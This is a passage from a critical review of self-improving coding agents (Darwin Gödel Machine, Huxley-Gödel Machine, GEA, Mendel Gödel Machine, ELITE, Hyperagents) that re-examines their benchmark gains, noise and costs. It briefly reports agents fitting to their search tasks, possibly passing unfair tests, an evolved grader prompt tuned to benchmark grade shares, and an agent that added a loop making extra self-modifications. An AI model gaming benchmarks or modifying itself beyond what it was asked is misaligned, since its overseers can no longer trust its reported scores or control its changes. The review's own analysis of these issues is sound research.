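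The 14-point gain also looks inflated. The plain shell scored much lower on these 50 tasks than on the full benchmark, where it reached 70.6%, while Live-SWE-agent scored about the same on both. If the scores come from the same runs, the gain on the other 450 tasks was only about 4 points.

### Weaker models get stuck

On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-nano's score fell from 44% to 14% when Xia and colleagues prompted it to create tools. The model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Similarly, GPT-3.5 made its own scaffold worse in the Self-Taught Optimizer.

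GPT-5-mini fell from 60% to 58%, a difference of one task, while GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%. Two earlier Claude models gained 4 and 6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14.

Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, and expect the benefit to grow as models improve. There is good evidence that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit, but the rest of the claim hasn't held up. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gained no more than GPT-5-mini, and the newer models that Guo and colleagues tested gained nothing on average.

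This also complicates Xia and colleagues' proposal to use Live-SWE-agent as a common scaffold for comparing models. A model's score would depend partly on how well it makes tools. They see this as an advantage because few benchmarks test that skill, but GPT-5-nano's 14% would be a poor measure of how well it fixes bugs.

### Mostly editors, viewers and search tools

Xia and colleagues grouped the tools by file name. Most of the recognisable groups are general tools for editing, viewing and searching files. The rest include a script that shows the difference between two files and one that applies a detailed patch to several files at once.

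A typical editing tool replaces, inserts or deletes text and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The shell command `sed` gives no such warning, so a model can continue as if it had changed a file when it hasn't. A typical search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the code around each match and stops after 20 matches. Without the tool, this would take a long command with many options.

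To see how much the tools vary, Xia and colleagues converted each script's text into a list of numbers and plotted the scripts so that similar ones appear close together. Editing tools formed only a loose cluster. Tools for most projects overlapped, but those for Open Library formed a separate group because that project uses unusual data formats.

Xia and colleagues take this variety as a sign that one fixed set of tools is not best for every task. The plot only partly supports this, because two editors can be written differently and still do the same job. The agent is also prompted to write an editor in every task, so it may be writing much the same program hundreds of times. Keeping one good editor and discarding only the specialised scripts would be an easy alternative to test.

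### Beside the offline searches

Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with three systems that search for a better agent in advance. On the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA scored 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, the later Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%, and Live-SWE-agent 65.0%.

The three lower scores come from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025). Every search started from the same base agent, which solved 40%, and allowed up to 800 task attempts. GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. Live-SWE-agent's score is comparable only if it also used GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default model in Xia and colleagues' experiments, scores 12 points higher than GPT-5-mini on the full benchmark, which is more than Live-SWE-agent's 8-point lead here.

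Xia and colleagues list a search time of 1,231 hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 512 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and none for Live-SWE-agent. Wang and colleagues measured the first two as hours of allocated processor time, and give 517 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, their own system. SICA's entry is "infinite loop" because after 360 attempts its prompts repeatedly exceeded the model's context limit.

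Live-SWE-agent instead builds its tools during each task, which cost an extra 12 cents per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The $22,000 that *Darwin Godel Machine* gives as the cost of one search would cover that extra expense for about 180,000 tasks.

Liu and colleagues later scored 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, higher than any of these results, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). They used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so again the scores are not directly comparable.

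The full benchmark allows a fairer comparison because all three agents used GPT-5-mini. The plain shell, a handwritten hundred-line scaffold, solved 59.8% of the 500 tasks, Live-SWE-agent solved 63.0%, and the best agent from a longer Huxley-Gödel Machine search solved 61.4%. That search started from an agent that solved 53.2% and took 8,000 task attempts, but its best agent beat the plain shell by less than 2 points. The search agent's score also comes from the tasks that guided the search, which tends to inflate it.

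## Later systems that change how parents are chosen and compared

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) chooses parents mainly by their own scores and puts each working child through the same series of tests. Four later systems change how the search picks parents, what evidence an edit starts from, or both. Three have higher reported scores than their rivals, and the fourth comes close without running any benchmark tasks during the search. But in the only comparison with repeated runs, the DGM and the first of these successors finished one task apart on a 60-task search set. So far, these changes have saved time more reliably than they have raised final scores.

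### Why a good agent can be a poor parent

Wang and colleagues released the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) in October 2025. They questioned an assumption behind both SICA and the DGM, that an agent with a good score will also have good descendants. This may not hold, because a score on a few dozen tasks is partly luck, which children don't inherit. An edit can also raise the score while making the code harder to change, for example by scattering special cases through the main loop. Tidying a tangled function may not raise the score immediately, but it can make later edits easier.

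A *clade*, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ]

Here a′ ranges over the final clade of agent *a*, which includes *a* itself, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. An agent that solves 40% of tasks but will have a descendant that solves 60% is a better parent than one that solves 50% and will never have a better descendant.

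Nobody can observe this value in the middle of a run, so HGM estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose a search has produced seven agents and tested each on 10 tasks (the numbers are invented):

| Agent | Parent | Own result | Pooled result of its clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | none (base agent) | 4 of 10 | 34 of 70 (49%) |
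| A | R | 6 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| B | R | 4 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| B2 | B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) |

A has a higher score than B, but the pooled results rank B as the better parent because A's children got worse and B's got better. For agents without children, such as B2, the estimate is just their own score, so the method only changes the ranking of agents that already have descendants.

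HGM estimates CMP with an average, although CMP is defined by a maximum. It narrows the gap between the two by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. For example, if B2 had attempted 40 tasks and solved 28, B's clade would have a success rate of 38 out of 60, or 63%.

HGM doesn't always edit the agent with the highest estimate. For each agent, it draws a random but plausible success rate from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a percentage, and then edits the agent with the highest draw. With S solved and F failed attempts in the clade, the distribution is

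Beta(τ × (1 + S), τ × (1 + F)),

where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At the start τ is 1, and A's draw would beat B's about 15% of the time. With three-quarters of the budget spent, τ is 4 and that chance falls to about 2%. The search therefore explores early and concentrates on the strongest clades late.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to every agent's true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. Under these conditions, the Gödel machine only has to choose between a parent and its child, and CMP is exactly the value required for that choice. HGM can only roughly estimate CMP, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

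### One task at a time

A new DGM agent normally attempts 60 tasks if it passes the first 10. HGM instead decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates a new agent when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the archive,

where N is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts, this rule allows about 55 agents. The same 800 attempts would pay for only 13 full tests of 60 tasks.

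An agent with only a few tests can look better than it is. Wang and colleagues ran many tests in parallel, and easy tasks tended to finish first, so many agents had perfect records after about 10 tasks. Their success rates then dropped quickly, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. HGM therefore picks its final agent using a cautious estimate that favours agents with more tests.

### How well pooled results predict descendants

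To check their estimate, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in the finished search trees. They measured how strongly each method's estimate correlated with that score. SICA and the DGM use an agent's own score as the estimate. For HGM, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, so the estimate couldn't include the result it was meant to predict.

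| Correlation with the best descendant's score | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests. HGM has the highest correlation in every row, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small.

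The comparison is also less direct than it looks. SICA and the DGM use the same kind of estimate but have different correlations, so the figures must come from different trees. In HGM's tree, agents with strong clades receive more edits and so have more chances of an exceptional descendant, which could explain part of the correlation. Agents in the same lineage also often share a best descendant, so the trees contain fewer independent data points than agents. A fairer test would compute both kinds of estimate on one tree grown by a neutral rule.

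### Two tasks ahead on an equal budget

The SWE-bench scores of SICA, the DGM and HGM that Xia and colleagues set beside Live-SWE-agent come from a comparison with a budget of 800 task attempts per method, in which GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Polyglot, where a larger Qwen3-Coder model edited the agents and a smaller one solved the tasks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

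| Method | SWE-bench tasks solved (of 60) | Polyglot tasks solved (of 59) | Processor hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 24 | 12 | |
| SICA | 30 | 15 | 572 |
| DGM | 32 | 16 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 | 18 | 347 |

HGM leads the DGM by two tasks on each benchmark. The standard error of a single score on 60 tasks is about four tasks, and Wang and colleagues give only one result per method. All the results also come from the search set. The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which adds some support, but the results are still weak evidence that HGM reaches a higher final score.

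The saving in time is much larger. On Polyglot, the DGM was allocated nearly seven times as many hours as HGM. Much of this difference probably comes from scheduling, because HGM starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, whereas the DGM's processors can sit idle. A DGM with the same scheduling might close much of the gap without changing how it picks parents.

HGM's 8,000-attempt run on the full SWE-bench Verified raised GPT-5-mini's score by 8.2 points, to 61.4%. For a held-out test, Wang and colleagues took SWE-bench Lite, another selection from SWE-bench, and removed the 93 tasks it shares with Verified. On the remaining 207, the score rose from 34.8% (72 tasks) to 40.1% (83 tasks). This 5.3-point gain is smaller than the 8.2 points on the search set, and part of it could be luck.

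Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design. With GPT-5-mini, HGM's agent solved 83 of the same 207 tasks, and the hand-built SWE-agent solved 82. HGM's agent with GPT-5 solved 101, and the best checked entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 100. The second comparison uses two different models, so it can't separate the quality of the scaffold from that of the model. "Human-level" fairly describes the first comparison if it means about as good as SWE-agent.

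The agents also produced some strange code. One gained a loop that makes several self-modifications whenever it is told to make one. Many wrote their changes to a patch file inside their own repository. The next edit then recorded changes to that patch file, and so on, until some lines began with a string of plus and minus signs. Wang and colleagues found these files "mind-bending" to read.

### Two parents that share their records

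HGM still edits each agent using evidence from that agent alone. If an agent in one branch of the tree develops a good search tool and an agent in another develops a good test runner, neither branch can use the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a group of agents, in practice two, as the parents of each new generation.

Their system, GEA, ranks the agents in the archive by

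score = α × √novelty,

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves. Novelty measures how different the agent's successes are from those of the four most similar agents, using one minus the cosine similarity for each pair. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04, while agent B solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.09. A's score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so B ranks higher. Weng and colleagues call novelty a mild bias, but here it outweighs a 10-point difference in success.

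The two top-ranked agents become parents, and their records are pooled. For each parent, the pool contains the edits made to its code so far, its attempt at one task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test outcome. OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and proposes changes for each parent, which then edits its own code. Each iteration produces two children.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM on SWE-bench, with each system creating about 60 new agents. They list nine tools they consider important to the gains. GEA's best agent has eight, and the DGM's best has five. The DGM run also discovered the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent. Five of the tools in GEA's best agent came from different parents.

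This is good evidence that sharing records lets discoveries spread, as GEA was designed to do. It doesn't establish that the additional tools raised the score, because Weng and colleagues chose the nine tools after the runs and don't report removing them one at a time. They also count 17 ancestors behind GEA's best agent and nine behind the DGM's, but that difference largely follows from the design, since eight rounds of editing with two parents each can bring in about 16 ancestors, whether or not their records were useful.

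### Scores from a run that changed models

GEA's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, while the DGM's best agent reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, GEA's score rose from 38.2% to 88.3%, and the DGM reached 68.3%.

To save money, Weng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 of GEA's 30 iterations on SWE-bench and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10. They switched models at the same relative point in the DGM run, which keeps the comparison between methods fair. But the rise in each curve reflects both better scaffolds and a better model, and the faster gains they report in the middle and late stages may partly come from the switch.

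The two SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of tasks. GEA's 71.0% is impossible on 60 tasks, and the DGM's 56.7% is impossible on 500. In the staged tests, only the top two agents attempt the full benchmark. The scores of the third- and fifth-best GEA agents, 63.3% and 58.3%, are possible on 60 tasks, as is the DGM's best score. GEA probably found better agents, since its fifth-best beat the DGM's best by one task, but the 14-point gap between the systems' top scores is unreliable.

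Live-SWE-agent (Xia et al.) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a hundred-line scaffold with a plain shell, solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GEA's search, which cost an estimated $13,000, reached about the same score.

The Polyglot result is more impressive because the search used only 10 of the 60 tasks in the larger test. A score of 88.3% corresponds to 53 solved tasks. Even if these include all 10 search tasks, the agent solved 43 of the 50 held-out tasks, or 86%. By the same reasoning, the DGM solved at least 62% of the held-out tasks. Weng and colleagues report only one full run of each method, so a lucky search could explain part of the gap.

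The GEA paper also measures how many iterations agents need to repair bugs planted in their own code. GEA took 1.4 iterations on average and the DGM took 5. However, GEA's broken agent was paired with a healthy agent from its original parent group, so the test mainly shows that a working example makes a repair easier.

### Comparing an agent's failures

Rong He analyzed the DGM logs and found that edits fixed the failures that prompted them no more often than they fixed other failures. One possible reason is that it is hard to identify the cause of a failure from that failure alone. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept HGM's rules for choosing agents but changed the evidence used to make each edit.

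The MGM system has three ways to start an edit. The first uses a single failed task, as in the DGM and HGM. The second is called *reaction-norm mutation*, after the biological term for how one genotype behaves in different environments. In this method, the agent compares its attempts at two tasks. At least one attempt must have failed, and preferably both. The agent looks for a pattern behind both attempts and makes a general change.

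Suppose an agent fails a Django task after a test command times out, and a Go task after a search prints too much text. An agent that looked at only one failure might extend the time limit or narrow the search, but the two failures together suggest that the shell tool handles long-running or verbose commands badly.

The third way, *cross-lineage hybridization*, compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If one succeeded, the other studies its log and writes its own version of whatever helped, rather than copying the code. To make such comparisons more common, MGM is more likely to test agents on tasks that another agent has already failed.

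Liu and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model in which each task depends on several features of the scaffold. If a failed task depends on four features, one of them faulty, a random guess finds the fault a quarter of the time. If a second failure has the same cause and shares only two of those features with the first, the chance rises to half. But if the two tasks failed for different reasons, the shared features may all be working properly. The proof that comparison helps assumes sound evidence, which excludes such pairs.

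The simulations have the same limitation, because Liu and colleagues set by hand how much more likely a comparison is to produce a correct repair. MGM outperforms HGM when they give it an advantage and behaves like HGM otherwise. The simulations show how much better diagnosis would help, but only real runs can show whether language models diagnose better from two logs than from one.

### Only the combination clearly beat HGM

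In those runs, HGM and MGM both used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had 200 task attempts and 24 edits. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved (of 60) | Polyglot tasks solved (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 41 | 30 |
| HGM | 44 | 46 |
| MGM | 47 | 55 |
| MGM without reaction-norm mutation | not reported | 47 |
| MGM without cross-lineage hybridization | not reported | 44 |

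The three-task lead on SWE-bench could easily be luck, but the nine-task lead on Polyglot is larger than the noise of a single test would normally produce. It is still unknown how much the result would vary if the whole search started again, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats.

The ablations make that uncertainty more important. Without cross-lineage hybridization, the search could still compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, but it solved two fewer tasks than HGM. The version that could only compare lineages solved one more than HGM. Neither kind of comparison shows a clear benefit by itself, but together they appear to add nine tasks. The two might reinforce each other, or the full MGM run might have been lucky. Running each version three times would help distinguish these explanations.

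The gain on Polyglot seems to extend beyond the search tasks. Liu and colleagues also report a score of 93.3%, which is consistent with solving 210 of the benchmark's 225 tasks. If 55 of those 210 were search tasks, the agent solved 155 of the other 166, which is also about 93%. Without further editing, the Polyglot agent raised the score from 41.7% to 55.0% on a sample from SWE-bench Multilingual and from 16.7% to 26.7% on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro. HGM's agent scored 43.3% and 13.3% on these samples.

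Liu and colleagues also ran the SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The base agent solved 45.0% of the 60 tasks, HGM's agent 70.0% and MGM's 75.0%. Guo and colleagues measured 75.2% for the same model with mini-SWE-agent on 436 Verified tasks, although the task sets differ, so the match is only approximate. The similar scores suggest that the base agent was limiting the model's performance and that MGM's search gained 30 points by removing that limit, as in the DGM's transfer tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

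### Choosing edits by reading the code

All of these searches spend most of their budget on testing agents. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed those tests from the search. Five of HGM's developers are co-authors. Their system, ELITE, follows a single lineage and works in five steps:

1. The model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
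2. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Ordinary scripts check that each version compiles, loads and keeps the required interfaces.
4. The model compares the surviving versions and decides which changes work together, overlap, conflict, are incomplete or add needless complexity. It then writes a new agent that combines the useful ones.
5. Stricter scripts test the new agent's tool calls and main loop. If it fails, the parent stays in place for the next generation.

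One combination merged two versions of the shell tool. The first reported whether a command had failed, but timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. The second returned all 100,000 lines but didn't report failures. The combined tool did both. A search that had to choose one version would have lost the other's improvement, at least for that generation.

The checks ensure that an agent runs but don't measure how well it performs. Without them, the average score on SWE-Bench Pro fell to 59.4%, below the base agent's 60.0%, and scores on two other benchmarks fell by 13 and 19 points. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first set of scripts rejected seven of 48 proposals, six of them by mistake. The second set rejected two of the seven combined agents.

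### Most of the gain came from one update

After that run ended, Ren and colleagues tested its agents on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The score rose from 60.0% to 81.7% in generation 2. Four more accepted updates, at generations 4, 5, 6 and 9, brought it to 86.7%, though it fell twice along the way. The other five generations, including the first, left the agent unchanged.

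The first update provided 21.7 of the 26.7 points. The later updates added 5 points, or three tasks, which is within the noise of a single test. Without scores, ELITE could not detect the two drops and return to an earlier agent. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive of earlier agents.

Of the seven separate versions behind the first update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The base agent had scored 60%, so six edits with different aims surprisingly each gained about 20 points. They may all have repaired the same fault in the base agent, or its score may have been low by chance. Either way, most of the improvement was easy to find and did not require a clever choice of parents. The combined agent scored higher than five of the seven versions, but not higher than the best.

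### Three runs of each method

Ren and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how much these searches vary between runs. They ran the DGM, HGM and ELITE three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, starting from the same base agent. The DGM and HGM used the 60 Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers used the samples from Verified and Polyglot, which appear to have 50 tasks each, only after the searches ended. The margins below are standard deviations between runs. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, only ELITE had repeated runs.

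| Model and benchmark | Base agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, SWE-Bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7 ± 1.7% | 88.3 ± 1.7% | 85.6 ± 1.0% |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3 ± 1.2% | 65.3 ± 3.1% | 73.3 ± 1.2% |
| DeepSeek, Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7 ± 1.2% | 64.7 ± 1.2% | 69.3 ± 2.3% |
| Qwen, SWE-Bench Pro | 33.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 45.6 ± 1.0% |
| Qwen, SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 56.7 ± 1.2% |
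| Qwen, Polyglot | 50.0% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 61.3 ± 1.2% |

On Pro with DeepSeek, HGM leads the DGM by 1.7 points, or one task, which is about the same as the variation between runs. With Qwen, the DGM leads by one task. The two-task leads in HGM's own paper are also no larger than expected from this kind of variation. Any improvement in the final score from HGM's way of choosing parents is too small for these experiments to detect.

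With DeepSeek, a DGM run took 43 hours and cost about $45, an HGM run took 16 hours and cost $30, and an ELITE run took 5 hours and cost $8. The DGM and HGM both used about 800 task attempts. Based on the reported hourly rates, the DGM made about 25 edits per run and HGM made about 59. HGM solved one more task than the DGM.

### Do the methods stop at the same level?

On the Pro tasks, the three methods finish within 3 points of each other with DeepSeek and within about 5 with Qwen, while changing the model moves the final score by almost 40 points. Each model may set a limit that all three methods approach. The methods could also finish close together because all the searches began with the same base agent and may have repaired the same large fault.

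The tasks may also limit the DeepSeek scores. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public Pro tasks broken, so scores above 85% suggest that this sample has fewer broken tasks than average or that the agents passed some unfair tests. In either case, few solvable tasks can be left. The model can still exceed the level that the three methods share. One variant of ELITE, which tested its seven versions on 30 Pro tasks in each round and kept the best, reached 91.7%.

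With DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM gained about 27 points on the tasks that guided their searches but almost nothing on the held-out benchmarks, Verified and Polyglot. Their held-out scores stayed flat throughout, so the search scores alone would have been misleading. ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot with the same model, so the model's ability can't explain why the DGM and HGM barely improved on those benchmarks.

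ELITE gained almost as much on Pro as the DGM and HGM did without using their 60 search tasks, so most of that gain was possible without fitting to those tasks. More likely, the base agent had a weakness that mattered far more on Pro than elsewhere. That doesn't explain why ELITE's other changes helped on Verified and Polyglot while those of the DGM and HGM didn't. Picking winners by score may be part of the reason, because the variant that did so scored 6 points higher than ELITE on Pro but 3 points lower on Verified and 7 lower on Polyglot. However, that was a single run, and the differences on the smaller samples amount to only two and four tasks. Testing all the final agents on Pro tasks outside the sample would show more directly whether the DGM and HGM had fitted to their search tasks.

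Ren and colleagues also started one ELITE run from mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, to see whether the method could improve a good scaffold. The Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The final agent also solved four more tasks on Verified and three more on Polyglot, out of about 50 each. The gain on Pro, seven tasks, is much smaller than with the DGM's weak base agent, but it continued after the first update. If further runs confirm this pattern, it would be better evidence for continued self-improvement than a faster rise from a weak starting agent.

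## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents rewrite their own tools and prompts, but the step for choosing what to improve is fixed. Its successors mostly changed which agents become parents. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper led by Jenny Zhang, who also led the DGM work, instead puts the whole improvement procedure into the code that agents can edit.

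The best evidence from these systems that self-editing can make an agent better at improving agents comes from an experiment that moved evolved meta agents to a field they had never worked in. Within 50 iterations, each of five such meta agents turned the original task agent into one that scored at least 55%. Starting from the same task agent, the original meta agent never produced one that scored above 13%. But the original meta agent was very weak, and further self-editing added almost nothing.

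### When task skill and editing skill come apart

Zhang and colleagues built the DGM on the assumption that an agent's coding score also reflects its skill at self-editing. This assumption may not hold outside coding. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems without becoming better at rewriting its own program.

Applying the DGM to poetry would require a coding agent to edit the code and a task agent to write the poems. The test would score only the poems, so if an edit made the coding agent worse at editing, the scores would not fall until it produced task agents that wrote worse poems.

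### Two agents in one program

A *hyperagent* is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can change any part of the program, including itself. Gödel Agent could already edit its own editing code, but DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) also keeps the DGM's archive, so an edit that breaks the agent doesn't end the run.

Both agents start simple. The task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and its printed instruction is just to modify any part of the codebase. The system also supplies the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but the instruction includes neither of these, nor a goal of raising scores.

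The editor is better than the one the DGM started with. It can already replace a passage of text and show selected lines, two features the DGM had to add itself.

Several things stay fixed:

- the model's weights
- the tasks and the program that scores them
- the number of iterations and the time limit for each
- the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment

The rule for choosing parents resembles the DGM's, but it compares each agent's score with the average of the three best agents' scores instead of a fixed 50%. It still uses only task scores and the number of working children. A good meta agent therefore spreads only indirectly, when its children inherit it and score well.

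### Scores in four fields

The researchers ran each experiment five times. In the table, the first model edits the agents and the second does the tasks.

| Field | Models | Iterations | Start | Median final score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (all of Polyglot) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 80 | 8.4% | 26.7% | 23.1–28.0% |
| Paper review | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o | 100 | 0% | 71.0% | 59.0–75.0% |
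| Robot reward design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both | 100 | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 |
| Grading olympiad solutions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini | 200 | 0% | 61.0% | 51.0–68.0% |

All the final scores come from held-out tasks, except that the full Polyglot benchmark also includes the 60 search tasks.

The paper calls the intervals 95% confidence intervals, but with this method and only five runs, each interval stretches from the worst run to the best. The method repeatedly samples five results from the runs, with replacement, and takes the median of each sample. The worst run is the median in about 6% of samples, too often for a 95% interval to exclude it.

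In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The starting score was 0% because the answers were in the wrong format. Guessing in the right format would score about 50%, since an agent in one run that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Perhaps 50 of the 71 points therefore come from learning the answer format. A hand-written reviewer from an earlier project scored 63.0%, within the range of the five runs.

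The robot result is smaller but more convincing. The agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance for a learning algorithm. The goal during the search was to walk forward, while the held-out task was to raise the torso as high as possible, which requires jumping. A reward for height alone makes the robot stand still and tall, which scores 0.348. All five runs beat that score, and the evolved agents almost always got the robot to jump.

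The editable procedure showed no benefit on coding. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, and the best run reached 38.0%. The DGM's three runs averaged 40.7%. The researchers call the two systems comparable, though the DGM had a diagnosis step that people designed for coding.

### A fixed meta agent, and no archive

The researchers also tested altered versions on paper review and robot reward design, which each run optimised together.

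| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 71.0% (59.0–75.0%) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0% (0–13.0%) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0% (0–56.0%) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51.0%) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM with a customised diagnosis | 59.0% (57.0–65.0%) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

On both tasks, every DGM-H run beat every run of the next three versions. If two versions were equally good, the chance of all five runs of one beating all five of the other would be 1 in 252. This is much stronger evidence than the DGM's ablations provided, since they had one run each.

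The fixed meta agent's poor performance is harder to explain. In most runs it failed to repair the answer format in 100 iterations, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the editing. A programmer who looked at the test results would probably have fixed the format at once. The meta agent probably failed because its instruction never pointed it to those results. A useful control would have been a fixed meta agent with one more sentence in its prompt, telling it to look at them.

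The customised DGM comes close to such a control. The original diagnosis prompt is about improving the agent's "coding ability" and is written for a GitHub issue and hidden tests. For the customised version, the researchers rewrote it to cover the task agent, its task and its results. That change alone raised the median from 0% to 59.0% in paper review and from 0 to 0.348 on the robot task. DGM-H scored higher still, but the ranges overlap and the researchers found no significant difference.

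The customised DGM did nearly as well as DGM-H, even though it still used a coding agent as its editor and scored only the task agent. This weakens the argument about mismatched skills. The original DGM seems to have failed mainly because its prompt was written for another field, and the advantage of DGM-H is that nobody had to rewrite the prompt.

The scoring rules also widened the gaps. An agent that failed a short first test in either field scored zero on every remaining task in both, so a formatting error in paper review could hide good work on the robot.

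### Measuring skill at improvement

To measure how well a meta agent improves other agents, the researchers define *improvement@k*, or imp@k. A meta agent *M* starts from a task agent *A* and produces up to *k* new task agents. A validation set, separate from the test set, decides which of them is best. Then

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A

*M* stays fixed throughout, so the measure captures the skill it already has and not what it might gain along the way.

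In an invented example, *A* scores 20% on the test set and *M* makes three new agents. They score 24%, 31% and 28% on the validation set, and 22%, 27% and 30% on the test set. The second agent has the highest validation score, so imp@3 is 27 − 20 = 7 points. Selecting the agent by test score would have given 10 points, but it would have favored agents that got lucky on the test set.

The measure depends heavily on the starting agent. Repairing a broken answer format can add 50 points, whereas a clever change to a good agent may add three. The measure also counts iterations rather than compute, and an evolved meta agent may make more model calls per iteration than the original, up to the time limit.

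### Moving the meta agent to a new field

The transfer test used meta agents from the runs on paper review and robot design. From each of the five runs, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, on average, with a discount of 40% per generation. For example, an agent that scores 40% and has two children at 50% and 40% and one grandchild at 60% gets

(0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 20) / 3 = 4.4 points.

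The new field was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task absent from the earlier runs. The task agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is how often its grades match those of human experts. The researchers transferred the whole hyperagent, one of its two parts, or nothing, then ran 50 iterations with the meta agent fixed.

| Evolved part moved | imp@50 in the five runs (points) | Median |
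|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 1, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0, 0, 10, 19, 56 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 55, 57, 62, 63, 66 | 62 |
| Both | 54, 60, 63, 63, 63 | 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The first and third rows provide a swap test of the original and evolved meta agents. The Self-Taught Optimizer tested only one improver this way, whereas here all five evolved meta agents clearly beat the original. Agents from the customised DGM had a median gain of 0 points in the new field, and their best run gained 1 point.

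Much of the 62-point gain may come from noticing and fixing the starting grader's answer format, which again caused it to score 0%. The result shows that the evolved meta agents can find an obvious fault that the original one missed, but not that they have better ideas once the obvious faults are gone.

In a further experiment, the researchers started DGM-H with an evolved meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader that already worked. After 200 iterations, the score on the 100 test tasks rose from 67.0% to 70.0%. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

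Even this gain seems to come partly from fitting the prompt to the benchmark. The evolved prompt lists how often each grade should occur, such as about 35% for a full score and 6% for an almost correct solution. Those expected shares could make the grader worse on a different mix of solutions. The new grader recognised 43 of the almost correct solutions, up from 13, but fewer of the fully correct ones, and the average size of its errors barely changed. The prompt also calls the "almost correct" grade rare but later recommends it for most good solutions.

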